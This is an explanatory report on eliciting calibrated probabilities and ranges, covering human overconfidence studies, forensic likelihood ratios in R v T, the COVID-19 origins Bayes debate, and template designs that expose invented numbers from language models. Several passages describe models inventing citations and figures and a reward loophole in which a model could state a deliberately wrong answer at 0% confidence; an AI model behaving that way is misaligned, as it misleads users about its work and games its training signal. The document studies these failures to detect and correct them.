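The way a form asks for a range makes a large difference to how often the range contains the truth. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author describe an experiment that collected 80% ranges in two ways. Some questions asked for the whole range at once. Others asked separately for a number people were 90% sure was too low and a number they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods should give the same range, but the ranges contained the truth 39% of the time with the first method and 57% with the second. If people's errors follow a bell curve, the ranges were about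 40% as wide as they needed to be with the first method and 62% with the second, so asking for the bounds separately made the ranges roughly one and a half times as wide, without giving anyone new information.

Two other formats helped. In a study described in *How To Survey Confidence* on Overcoming Bias, experts gave realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the range contained the truth. Their 80% ranges contained it 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3). In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran divided the full span of possible values into bins and had people give a probability for each one. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it, perhaps because it made people consider values they would otherwise have left out.

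Expertise did not help in the same way. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. People's 90% ranges typically contain the truth only about half the time, and the experts were about as overconfident as the novices. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which raised the hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it by about the same amount.

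### Does it help to break a judgement into parts?

Many templates rest on an old principle of decision analysis, that a person who can't judge a difficult quantity directly should judge its components and combine them. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) tested this in *Divide and conquer?* on uncertain quantities of the kind found in an almanac. One group estimated five points of a probability distribution for each quantity directly. A second group estimated components that the experimenters had chosen, and a formula combined them. A third group chose its own components and formula.

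Neither kind of breakdown significantly improved the accuracy of the central estimates or the calibration of the distributions, but using components did change the direction of the error. People who judged the quantities directly tended to guess too low, and the truth often lay above the value they had been 99% sure it would not exceed. People who used components tended to guess too high, and the truth often lay below the value they had been 99% sure it would exceed.

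Earlier results had been more encouraging, and *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) identified when breaking a problem down helps. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two published studies and found that it improved accuracy for nine extreme and highly uncertain quantities, but not for six others. Their own experiments, on ten problems, gave a similar result, and breaking the problem down often made estimates of ordinary quantities worse.

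Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an estimate is the product of three components, and a typical guess at each is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2. That is a big improvement on a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of ten, as can easily happen with numbers in the billions. But it is worse than a direct guess at a familiar quantity if the person could get within a factor of 1.5. If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3.4, which may be why people who used components overestimated.

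Probabilities can be broken down too. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. They could judge the probability of a claim directly, or they could judge how probable a related event was and how probable the claim was with and without it. A formula combined these three numbers into an overall probability. The calculated probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones and varied less when the students retook the questionnaire. The superforecasters' prompt left out some of these steps. The students' result suggests that such a template can work when it asks for every number the formula needs, at least for facts that people partly know.

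There is less evidence about forecasts. According to a passage collected in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, researchers have rarely compared forecasts built from components with a control group's overall judgements. In two such comparisons, people predicted a series of figures better when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately, and when they judged several simultaneous disruptions one at a time. In both cases, they had a record of past values in front of them, unlike a manager with one resignation and no launch records.

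### A shoeprint in the Court of Appeal

*R v T*, an English murder case from 2010, involved the dispute closest to the manager's likelihood ratio of 4. The evidence against T included marks at the crime scene that matched a pair of Nike trainers. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) describes how the prosecution's expert worked out how strong the match was as evidence.

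If T's shoes had made the marks, the sole pattern was certain to match. About 20% of the shoes in the forensic service's database had the same pattern, so the expert took the probability of a match with someone else's shoes to be 0.2. The likelihood ratio for the pattern was therefore 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. The expert assumed that about half of such trainers would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Multiplying these by the ratios for size and damage gave about 100. In the written report, the expert left out all of this and wrote that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that T's shoes had made the marks. The service's scale used "moderate" for ratios between 10 and 100, and "moderately strong" for ratios just above 100.

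The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal. The judges objected strongly to the missing calculation, and also to the calculation itself. They accepted probabilities for DNA, where there are good data, but said that in footwear cases probabilities gave only a "verisimilitude of mathematical probability". They noted that the database held only 8,122 shoes, while people in Britain buy some 42 million pairs of sports shoes a year. They also ruled that footwear experts should not use likelihood ratios, even to reach an opinion expressed in words. Experts should not call such an opinion "scientific" either, because, as the summary in *T, Regina v* explains, a jury might think it more precise and objective than it was.

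The size of the database was the weaker of these complaints. If the 20% came from all 8,122 shoes, sampling error would put the ratio for the pattern between about 4.8 and 5.2. The choice of database matters far more. Under cross-examination, the expert said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole between 1996 and 2006, and that shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in the previous seven years. The periods don't match, but if we take these figures at face value, about one pair in 380 had the pattern. That would raise the ratio from 5 to 380, and the total from about 100 to more than 7,000.

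Redmayne and colleagues argue that the smaller figure was probably better. The database consisted of shoes from crime suspects, whose taste in trainers may be closer to that of other possible culprits than the general public's is. The researchers concede that choosing a comparison group always takes judgement. In their view, the court should have asked whether the data were good enough to support the expert's modest conclusion.

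They also defend the ratios against the wording the judges preferred, that T's shoes "could have made" the marks, which the judges considered more precise. That wording would be equally true of every other shoe with the same sole, and jurors may hear it as "probably did". Redmayne and colleagues compare it with the case of Barry George, who was convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. Prosecutors had relied on a particle of firearm residue in George's pocket, but new evidence at a later appeal showed that such a particle was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun, so the likelihood ratio was 1. Saying that the particle "could have come from the gun" would have been true, but would have hidden the fact that it didn't help to show whether George had fired it.

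Morrison (2012), another critic, similarly argued in *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* that the ratio is a way of reasoning about evidence and doesn't itself depend on databases, though Morrison strongly prefers to have them. According to Open University course material, the explicit calculation also made it possible to find a mistake in the expert's reasoning that would probably have gone unnoticed with only the word "moderate" to go on.

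A ruling the next year, in *R v South*, shows that a rule discouraging numbers can leave experts freer to state opinions that have less evidence behind them. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) explains that the ruling allowed a shoeprint expert to present the "verbal equivalent" of a likelihood ratio whose exact value was uncertain. The expert could even say how probable it was that a shoe had made the mark, as long as this was a personal judgement based on experience and not on systematically collected data.

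*R v T* supports designing a template to show every ratio and its source. It gives much less support for showing their product. The 5 had a source that the defence could dispute, but the 2 for wear was an assumption. Once the expert had multiplied all the ratios to get 100, the result no longer showed that difference.

### Six answers about the origin of COVID-19

Such products can differ widely, as they did in a public debate where both sides used Bayes' rule. Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that applies the rule to contested questions, and he offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusion that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller took the bet and argued that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. Both judges decided for Miller. In Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared his own calculation with those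 of the two debaters, the two judges and another viewer, Daniel Filan. A reader later listed the figures as powers of ten, which the table converts into odds.

| Who made the estimate | Odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 against |
| Filan | 25 to 1 against |
| Will Van Treuren (judge) | 320 to 1 against |
| Eric Stansifer (judge) | 1,300 to 1 against |
| Miller | 500 billion billion to 1 against |

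The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor with 23 zeros. This gap overstates the disagreement, because Miller's number was partly a joke. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologised for presenting it without enough context. Miller was responding to Wilf, who had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 during the debate to illustrate where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error. Wilf later asked Alexander to use figures that included such an allowance, but Miller never prepared any. The comparison therefore mixed figures that allowed for human error with figures that did not.

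Without Miller, the estimates still differ by a factor of more than 500,000. Estimates from the four people with no stake in the result differ by a factor of about 80, or 50 by Alexander's own count.

Much of the gap comes from the fact that the first known cluster of cases was at a seafood market. Miller reasoned that about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 was a vendor there, so if the virus had leaked from a laboratory and spread through the city, the chance that it would first appear among those vendors was 1 in 10,000. Wilf replied that a likelihood ratio also needs the chance of an outbreak at that market if the virus came from animals, which Wilf put at under 3%. With Miller's figure, the ratio would then be no more than 300 to 1. Wilf also thought that a large, crowded, wet market was a likely place for any outbreak to take hold, and that putting the chance below 1% after a lab leak was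 highly overconfident. Using 1% instead of 1 in 10,000 lowers the ratio to no more than 3 to 1. Rootclaim calculated that treating the market as negligible evidence would be enough to change Alexander's estimate to a 94% chance of a lab leak.

These people chose their figures carefully after weeks or years on the evidence, and each could give reasons for every entry. Those reasons showed which way the evidence pointed and sometimes roughly how strongly, but the formula needed exact ratios, and small differences in them compounded.

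The entries also depended on each other, which made this worse. On his slide, Miller multiplied about twenty probabilities, including a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose one odd feature of the virus and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add another. Together these give 1 in 200. But as Alexander points out, scientists who make one unusual choice may well be making several on purpose, so the second feature is much weaker evidence once we know about the first. Murphy saw the same double counting when an agent rated each search result on its own.

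Both judges had reached their verdicts largely by ordinary reasoning, and both had doubts about Bayesian calculation. Stansifer was not convinced that it was an appropriate way to reach an answer, and included a calculation mainly because doing so seemed fair after criticising Rootclaim's. Van Treuren thought such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity" and tend to hide intuition in the inputs.

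Plausible-looking ratios can easily multiply into large odds. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a paper that multiplies four factors of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a lab leak. If each factor were a third as large, the odds would be 184 to 1. The post doesn't judge the paper's conclusion, but it identifies the likelihoods, rather than the priors, as the main difficulty, which fits the debate over the market.

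Alexander suggested that Rootclaim train five people in its method and see whether they independently reached similar answers. Until someone does that, there is little reason to think the calculation measures anything more stable than the judgement of the person doing it. Alexander also acknowledges that ordinary argument may be no better. If one person is 99% sure of a leak and another is 99% sure of the opposite, their odds differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, but nobody notices because neither has written the odds down.

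### When finer numbers are worth having

The best evidence for using numbers comes from forecasting tournaments. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied 888,328 numerical probability forecasts of world events. They rounded the forecasts to match common verbal categories, including those recommended for intelligence analysts, and this consistently made them less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, on questions that resolved quickly, or on one scoring rule.

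The finer distinctions therefore contained information that a verbal scale would have lost. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a problem, but that here coarse scales discarded the judgements of the best forecasters in particular. Jeffrey Friedman, another of the researchers, noted that precision helped most with very rare events. Suppose a verbal scale turns everything below 14% into "remote", which readers take to mean 7%. A calibrated forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and replacing it with 7% makes that score 36% worse. Rounding worsens the score much less in the middle of the scale.

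Friedman, Baker and colleagues took forecasts that were already numerical and made them coarser, so they did not test whether writing a number makes someone think better. Their result also depends on who wrote the numbers, since the tournament forecasters' extra digits were justified, but the models Dai and Wang tested gained nothing from a finer scale.

Training was one reason for the forecasters' success. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues reported that a lesson of under an hour, which taught habits such as looking for comparable past cases, improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with forecasters who had no lesson. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues followed thousands of people over three years and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by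 only about three percentage points. Training reduced that gap further, and working in teams improved accuracy. The questions were about single events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note in *The Future of Risk Management* (2019) that sceptics since John Stuart Mill have doubted that probabilities apply to such events at all.

However, good forecasters can reach a precise probability without filling in a likelihood ratio for every piece of evidence. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander reviewed Philip Tetlock's book on superforecasters and noted that many of them are very good at mathematics but tend to say they don't explicitly use numbers while working out a forecast. Murphy's agent also did better when it revised its probability freely than when software combined its ratings.

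### Is a rough number better than none?

In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), Alexander argued that an honest guess put through the right formula often beats intuition. The main example is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women tested have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. Alexander argued that a doctor who had forgotten the 1% would probably still get a better answer by putting even a poor guess into the formula than by relying on intuition.

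For example, a guess of 5% gives an answer of 30%. Even a guess of 10%, which is ten times too high, gives 48%, much closer to the correct answer than 80% is.

But the doctor makes up only one number. The two rates for the test come from real data and give a likelihood ratio of about 8. On the manager's form, the ratio is itself the guess, and the manager's intuition has no known error for the formula to correct. The lab leak debate had dozens of guessed ratios, and Alexander said of that attempt to apply Bayes' rule directly to a hard question that "it doesn't work", because there is too much evidence and it is too hard to quantify. The two positions are compatible because one made-up number can improve a decision when the other numbers are good, but a long chain of made-up numbers can produce almost any result.

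In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained how much weight such estimates deserve. He was worried by rough calculations that made some charities look hundreds of times better than others. He proposed treating each calculation as one noisy measurement and using it to update the centre and spread of a prior based on how good charities usually are.

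Suppose that charities typically achieve 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. A rough calculation puts one charity at 20 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and a careful study puts another at 3 units, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging each estimate with the typical value, weighted by precision, gives about 1.2 units for the first charity and 2 for the second. Someone who took the original estimates literally would strongly favor the first charity, although the second is the better choice.

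This answers the objection that a rough number must be either trusted or thrown away, because the rough calculation still moves the first charity slightly above average. But the correction works only if the stated standard deviation reflects the real uncertainty. If the person who made the rough calculation had claimed a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the first charity would have come out at 10.5. People and models both usually give ranges that are too narrow, so they tend to get wrong the figure this correction depends on.

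### Do readers trust precise figures more?

In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found that people think someone who gives a more precise estimate is more confident, and are more inclined to rely on that person. But precision that looks unwarranted can count against an adviser. A forecast of a 23% chance of snow, which Redmayne and colleagues use as an example of false precision, might make some readers more suspicious than a forecast of 20%.

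Readers also expect too much of experts. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to predict how experts' and novices' ranges would perform, and both groups wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident. A narrow range from a knowledgeable source is therefore doubly persuasive, even though the experts' narrower ranges cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge.

Words cause a different problem. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* that people interpret phrases such as "very likely" differently but commonly prefer them to numbers. If the manager reads "a delay is quite possible" as 60% and a colleague reads it as 25%, they may agree on the wording but make opposite plans.

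Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals for *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Contrary to what critics of numbers had feared, professionals who received a probability as a number were less willing to support risky action than those who received it in words, and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose judgement was poorest.

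So a number may harm the person who writes it more than the person who reads it. But these readers were professionals who routinely weigh uncertain reports, and a manager reading a completed template may be less cautious. A template also adds cues that the experiment lacked, such as labelled fields and correct arithmetic.

### How far the comparison with models goes

A model filling in a template once most closely resembles a person answering a survey. Neither finds out whether the answer was right, and both tend to answer when they know little and to give ranges that are too narrow. By contrast, the people whose precise probabilities proved valuable forecast many questions, saw how each one resolved and received a score. Subject knowledge was no substitute for this feedback, as the information technology professionals showed. They had learned about their industry through their work, but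 had never had their ranges scored there.

A developer can give a model something similar by training it on the outcomes of its forecasts, as with the model that predicted supply chain disruptions. But that training happens before the manager opens the template. After the model writes a ratio of 4 for the resignation, it gets no feedback on how the launch went, and it will normally produce ratios the same way in the next chat. The manager could still learn from the scores by keeping the forms and comparing them with what happened.

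People also make more varied mistakes than copies of one model do. Teams did better in the tournaments partly because their members knew different things. Flash-Lite's repeated priors shared the same errors, so averaging them didn't help. The six COVID-19 estimates disagreed so widely that readers could tell none of them was a measurement. A single model asked six times might well have given six similar answers, leaving readers without that warning.

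## How can a template ask for numbers without getting invented ones?

A manager who relies on one model never sees anyone else's conflicting estimates, so the template itself has to show which numbers have a source. Suppose the manager's template now covers three pieces of evidence and the length of the delay, and the model fills it in like this:

- Prior: 20%
- Head of engineering resigned: likelihood ratio 4
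- Product failed a security test: likelihood ratio 3
- News report of turmoil in the engineering team: likelihood ratio 2
- Posterior: 86%
- 95% interval for the delay: 4 to 8 weeks

A better version has the model report what it found and leaves the calculations to software:

1. Base rate: which past launches the model is using for comparison, how many there were, how many were late, and a quotation from the source. The model can instead enter "no base rate found".
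2. Each piece of evidence: its source, whether it repeats another item, which way it points (late, on time, neither or "cannot tell") and how strongly (weak, moderate or strong).
3. Posterior: the model leaves this blank, and software calculates it from the entries above.
4. Delay: a best estimate and a 95% range in weeks, or "cannot estimate". Software then adjusts the range using the model's past errors.

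Some of these changes have much better support than others.

| Change | Support | Tested on numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow "cannot tell" | Good for some models, poor for others | A little, but mostly on text |
| Require a source for the base rate | Fairly good | Yes |
| Replace exact ratios with direction and strength | Indirect | No direct comparison |
| Leave the arithmetic to software | Good for correct sums, mixed for better forecasts | Yes |
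| Correct the range using past errors | Good if the past cases are similar | Yes |

### Leaving a field empty

Because models differ so much in how often they use an escape value, Usman advises developers to measure the rate for their own model. The test should include control cases where the evidence is present, because otherwise a model that always entered "cannot tell" would get a perfect score.

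An escape value can also distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence, which a probability of 50% cannot do. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them with code and pursues the ones whose results most change the model's stated belief. The original system measured belief in a hypothesis by having GPT-4o answer "true" or "false" 30 times and turning the counts into a probability distribution. A February 2026 update added the option "cannot comment".

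The option reduces the number of answers that count. The system starts with a flat distribution, in which every probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If all 30 answers are "uncertain", the distribution centres on 50% with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If 26 answers are "cannot comment" and four are "uncertain", it still centres on 50%, but the standard deviation is about 19 points. If all 30 are "cannot comment", the distribution stays flat.

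The design is sensible, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report a separate test of it. The 9 points are also too narrow if the 30 answers share the same errors, as repeated answers from one model often do.

### A source for the base rate

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) reports an experiment in which models extracted engineering values from test records and had to copy a supporting quotation for each one. Software then checked that the quotation appeared in the records and matched the value's numbers and units, and it blanked any value that failed. This check replaced the remaining plausible errors with visible gaps, but it also removed some correct values, and asking for quotations caused some new errors.

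A genuine quotation can still be used to support the wrong entry. The model Qwen-plus gave 65 g as the level at which a test should be aborted. The sentence it quoted mentioned 65 g, so the general check accepted the value, and only a rule written for that field removed it. The manager's model could similarly support its 20% by quoting that one in five software projects is cancelled, even though that is not a rate of late launches.

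The template should therefore require the comparison group and the counts as well as the quotation. The counts also show how precise the base rate is. Two late launches out of ten and 200 out of 1,000 both give 20%, but the smaller sample is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%.

Scientific writing provides similar evidence. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, had two commercial models draft text under pressure to cover a topic fully. The models invented up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out missing evidence. When rules restricted them to the supplied evidence, they invented none and marked gaps with placeholders. The tests on reported results, which are closer to a template's quantitative fields, are only preliminary.

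Vandeventer and colleagues add that a retrieved document is not the same as the records behind a number. A model could cite a real report on software launches and still have no basis for its 20%. AuditForecast avoids this problem by calculating its base probabilities, which accounted for most of its accuracy.

### Rough strengths and exact arithmetic

A template could ask for rough strengths instead of exact ratios, because models are often better at identifying the direction of an effect than its size, as Zou and Liu found with regression coefficients. But that finding is only indirect support, and Murphy's model often got even the direction wrong when it wrote log ratios itself.

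Software can't multiply the word "moderate", so the template's designer has to define it numerically. Suppose "moderate" means a ratio between 2 and 4. The model marks the resignation and the failed security test as moderate evidence of a delay. It marks the news report as a repeat of the resignation, so the software ignores the report. With a starting probability of 20%, two ratios of 2 give 50% and two ratios of 4 give 80%, so the manager now sees that range instead of a single figure of 86%.

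The definition of "moderate" is still arbitrary, but the manager can see it, change it and eventually fit it to the outcomes of past launches. A manager who would act only above 60% also learns that the decision depends on exactly how strong the evidence is, which the 86% figure did not show.

Agarwal and colleagues made a similar change, replacing "true" and "false" with five answers ranging from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They argue that a model with a moderate leaning will choose "true" too often when it has only two options. But their categories describe belief in a hypothesis, not the strength of one piece of evidence.

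Software prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it can still apply a questionable formula. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o was 96% confident that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its own estimate fell to 51%. Their software combined the two sets of answers and got 74%, which they present as the better result because it keeps some of the prior.

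But if the facts on each side were equally strong, their likelihood ratios would cancel, and the probability should have stayed at 96% under the odds form of Bayes' rule. The 74% is roughly the average of the model's answers before and after it saw the facts, so it depends on how many answers of each kind the system collects. The same update added a setting for the weight of new evidence, which at least makes that choice visible.

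Murphy's agent forecast better when it revised its probability freely, so the manager should also ask for an overall probability in a separate chat. Scoring both figures after the launches would show which one to trust more.

The range for the delay is easier to improve. If the manager has enough similar past launches, software can widen the range by conformal prediction. With the factor of 1.5 from the earlier example, the new range extends 1.5 times the full width of the old one on each side of the estimate. For an estimate of 6 weeks with a range of 4 to 8 weeks, that is 6 weeks each way, so the new range is 0 to 12 weeks. Without enough past cases, the template should label the range "uncorrected". People gave wider and more accurate ranges when asked for the lower and upper bounds separately, but expecting the same from models is an extrapolation.

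### Six checks on a field

A redesigned template can still contain invented entries. Singh and colleagues note that these are harder to detect in JSON fields than in ordinary text because they look structurally correct. Reading the form more carefully therefore won't help much, but changing the input and rerunning the prompt can expose them. The table shows how to test the resignation's likelihood ratio of 4 in the original template this way.

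| Check | Result if the ratio is sound | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the resignation but keep the field | Blank, or about 1 | Still near 4, so the number is a default |
| Replace it with irrelevant news | About 1 | Still near 4, so any news counts as evidence |
| Reverse it | Below 1 | Above 1, so the model ignores the direction |
| Rename the company or the answer options | Still about 4 | A large change, so labels affect the number |
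| Ask for the two underlying probabilities in fresh chats | They give a ratio of about 4 | A very different ratio, so the model has no settled view |
| Delete the field | The final answer changes | No change, so the answer didn't depend on the written ratio |

The manager should run each version about ten times, because a model's answers vary. The labels in the fourth check must also carry no information. Otherwise the model is right to change its answer, as Opus did when Zou and Liu hid the names of a dataset's features.

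The following results are made up to show how to read the checks:

| Version | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ratio of 4 |
| Resignation removed | Ratio of 3 |
| "The company repainted its lobby" | Ratio of 3 |
| "The head of engineering turned down a job elsewhere" | Ratio of 0.8 |
| Company renamed | Ratio of 4 |
| Resignation rates from fresh chats | 12% if late, 8% if on time, so a ratio of 1.5 |
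| Ratio field deleted | Posterior of 49% instead of 50% |

The model gives a ratio of 3 with no evidence, so most of the 4 is a default. The resignation raises the ratio only by a factor of about 1.3, which is close to the 1.5 from the separate chats. The ratio seems to depend on which way the evidence points, because it falls below 1 when the evidence is reversed. Renaming the company doesn't change the ratio, but that is weak support for the number, because a default would be just as stable.

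In the new template, the right entry for the resignation would be "late, weak". On its own, a ratio of 1.5 raises the prior from 20% to only 27%. Deleting the field barely changes the posterior, so the model reaches about 50% without writing a ratio. It may still have taken the resignation into account in some other way, which the manager could test by running the first three checks on the posterior itself.

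Researchers have used several of these checks on forecasts and priors, but applying the full set to likelihood ratios is an extrapolation. A ratio could pass every check and still be twice as large as it should be, because the checks test how a number behaves rather than whether it is correct.

### Why a scoring rule can reward honesty

A template can only collect numbers that a model is able to give. Training can improve those numbers if it uses a proper scoring rule, which rewards the model for stating its true probability.

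The Brier score is one of them. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it states 90%, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25, and stating 50% also costs 0.25. In general, for a true probability *p* and a stated probability *q*:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

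The number the model states doesn't affect the first part of the last expression. The second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the lowest penalty by answering honestly.

Without the squares, the rule would reward exaggeration, because the model would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% but only 0.30 by stating 100%.

The Brier score has a loophole when a model chooses its own answers. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding one point for a correct answer:

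reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − the same 1 or 0)²

If the model states its true probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here because its penalties have no limit and adding one point for correctness isn't enough to offset them. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

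### What the reward did in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They compared training on the new reward with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, and tested each model with and without a prompt to analyse its uncertainty first.

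The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The unfamiliar tasks were six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | Uncertainty analysis | Familiar task | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 37 | 46 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 34 | 39 |
| New reward | No | 9 | 26 |
| New reward | Yes | 3 | 21 |

Accuracy on the familiar task was about the same with the new reward (62%) as with ordinary training (63%). On that task, prompting the ordinarily trained model for an analysis reduced the gap by only 3 points, while the new reward reduced it by 28 points without any analysis. This suggests that adding instructions to a template may not be enough to fix its confidence field.

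The new reward also made stated confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After ordinary training, it did no better than chance, but with the new reward, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time on the familiar task and 68% on the unfamiliar ones.

A gap of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The Brier score on those tasks was 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The reward applied to the model's confidence in its own answers, so using it to improve priors or likelihood ratios is an extrapolation.

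### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the process of updating. In their main task, a simulated customer chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds. The assistant must predict each choice by working out how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after one round and no more often after five. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

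Qiu and colleagues then trained the model on two sets of example conversations. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the customer went on to choose. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows Gemma's accuracy in the final round.

| Task | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
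|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels, not used in training | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping, not used in training | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Training on imperfect guesses worked better than training on correct answers, and small Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the guesses teaching a model to stay uncertain while it has little evidence.

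In the part of the study closest to a quantitative field, models rated the customer's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and software used the ratings to choose a flight. This generally worked better than asking the model to choose directly, which seems to conflict with Murphy's finding that free updating beat a calculation. The results may differ because a known formula links preferences to choices in the flight task, but no such formula links a resignation to a late launch.

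Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models*, examined the internal activity of the trained Gemma models. The one trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on right answers. Its internal activity also contained more accurate estimates of the customer's preferences. Transferring those estimates into the other model improved its recommendations, though not to the same level. Training on Bayesian guesses therefore seems to teach a model to estimate preferences and use those estimates, as well as to choose similar flights.

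The models were small, and every task was about a customer's preferences. Nobody trained them to write likelihood ratios for news events, so it's unclear whether the benefit would carry over to the manager's template.

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

Most users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can correct its probabilities after it gives them. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. A small language model with one billion parameters reads a forecasting question and another model's forecast, and produces a distribution of possible probabilities. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is.

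Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on both outcomes and human forecasts, because outcomes alone can't determine how wide the distribution should be. For example, a single yes-or-no outcome fits a distribution centred on 60% equally well whether its standard deviation is 7 points or 20. Disagreement between human forecasters, or movement in a market price, provides the missing information about width.

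On 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, the calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Platt scaling, a simpler method that fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes, achieved much of that gain, reaching 0.129. The human crowd scored 0.061, although its average included market prices from shortly before the questions closed, when more news was available.

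A version of the calibrator that saw only the question scored 0.140. This very small model, trained on past outcomes, did slightly better than Sonnet's uncorrected probabilities. Adding Sonnet's forecasts improved the calibrator's score to about 0.126, so the forecasts contained useful information, but the raw percentages were too extreme to use without correction.

Dai and colleagues also asked models how confident they were in their forecasts. Forecasts given with higher confidence did not reliably have smaller errors, but the spread of the calibrator's distribution did increase with the size of the errors. So a second field in the manager's template, asking for confidence in the first number, would probably add little.

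The simpler corrections transferred poorly to new kinds of questions. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251, while the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator improved it to 0.228. A manager who fits a correction to one supplier's launches should test it on another supplier's launches before using it there.
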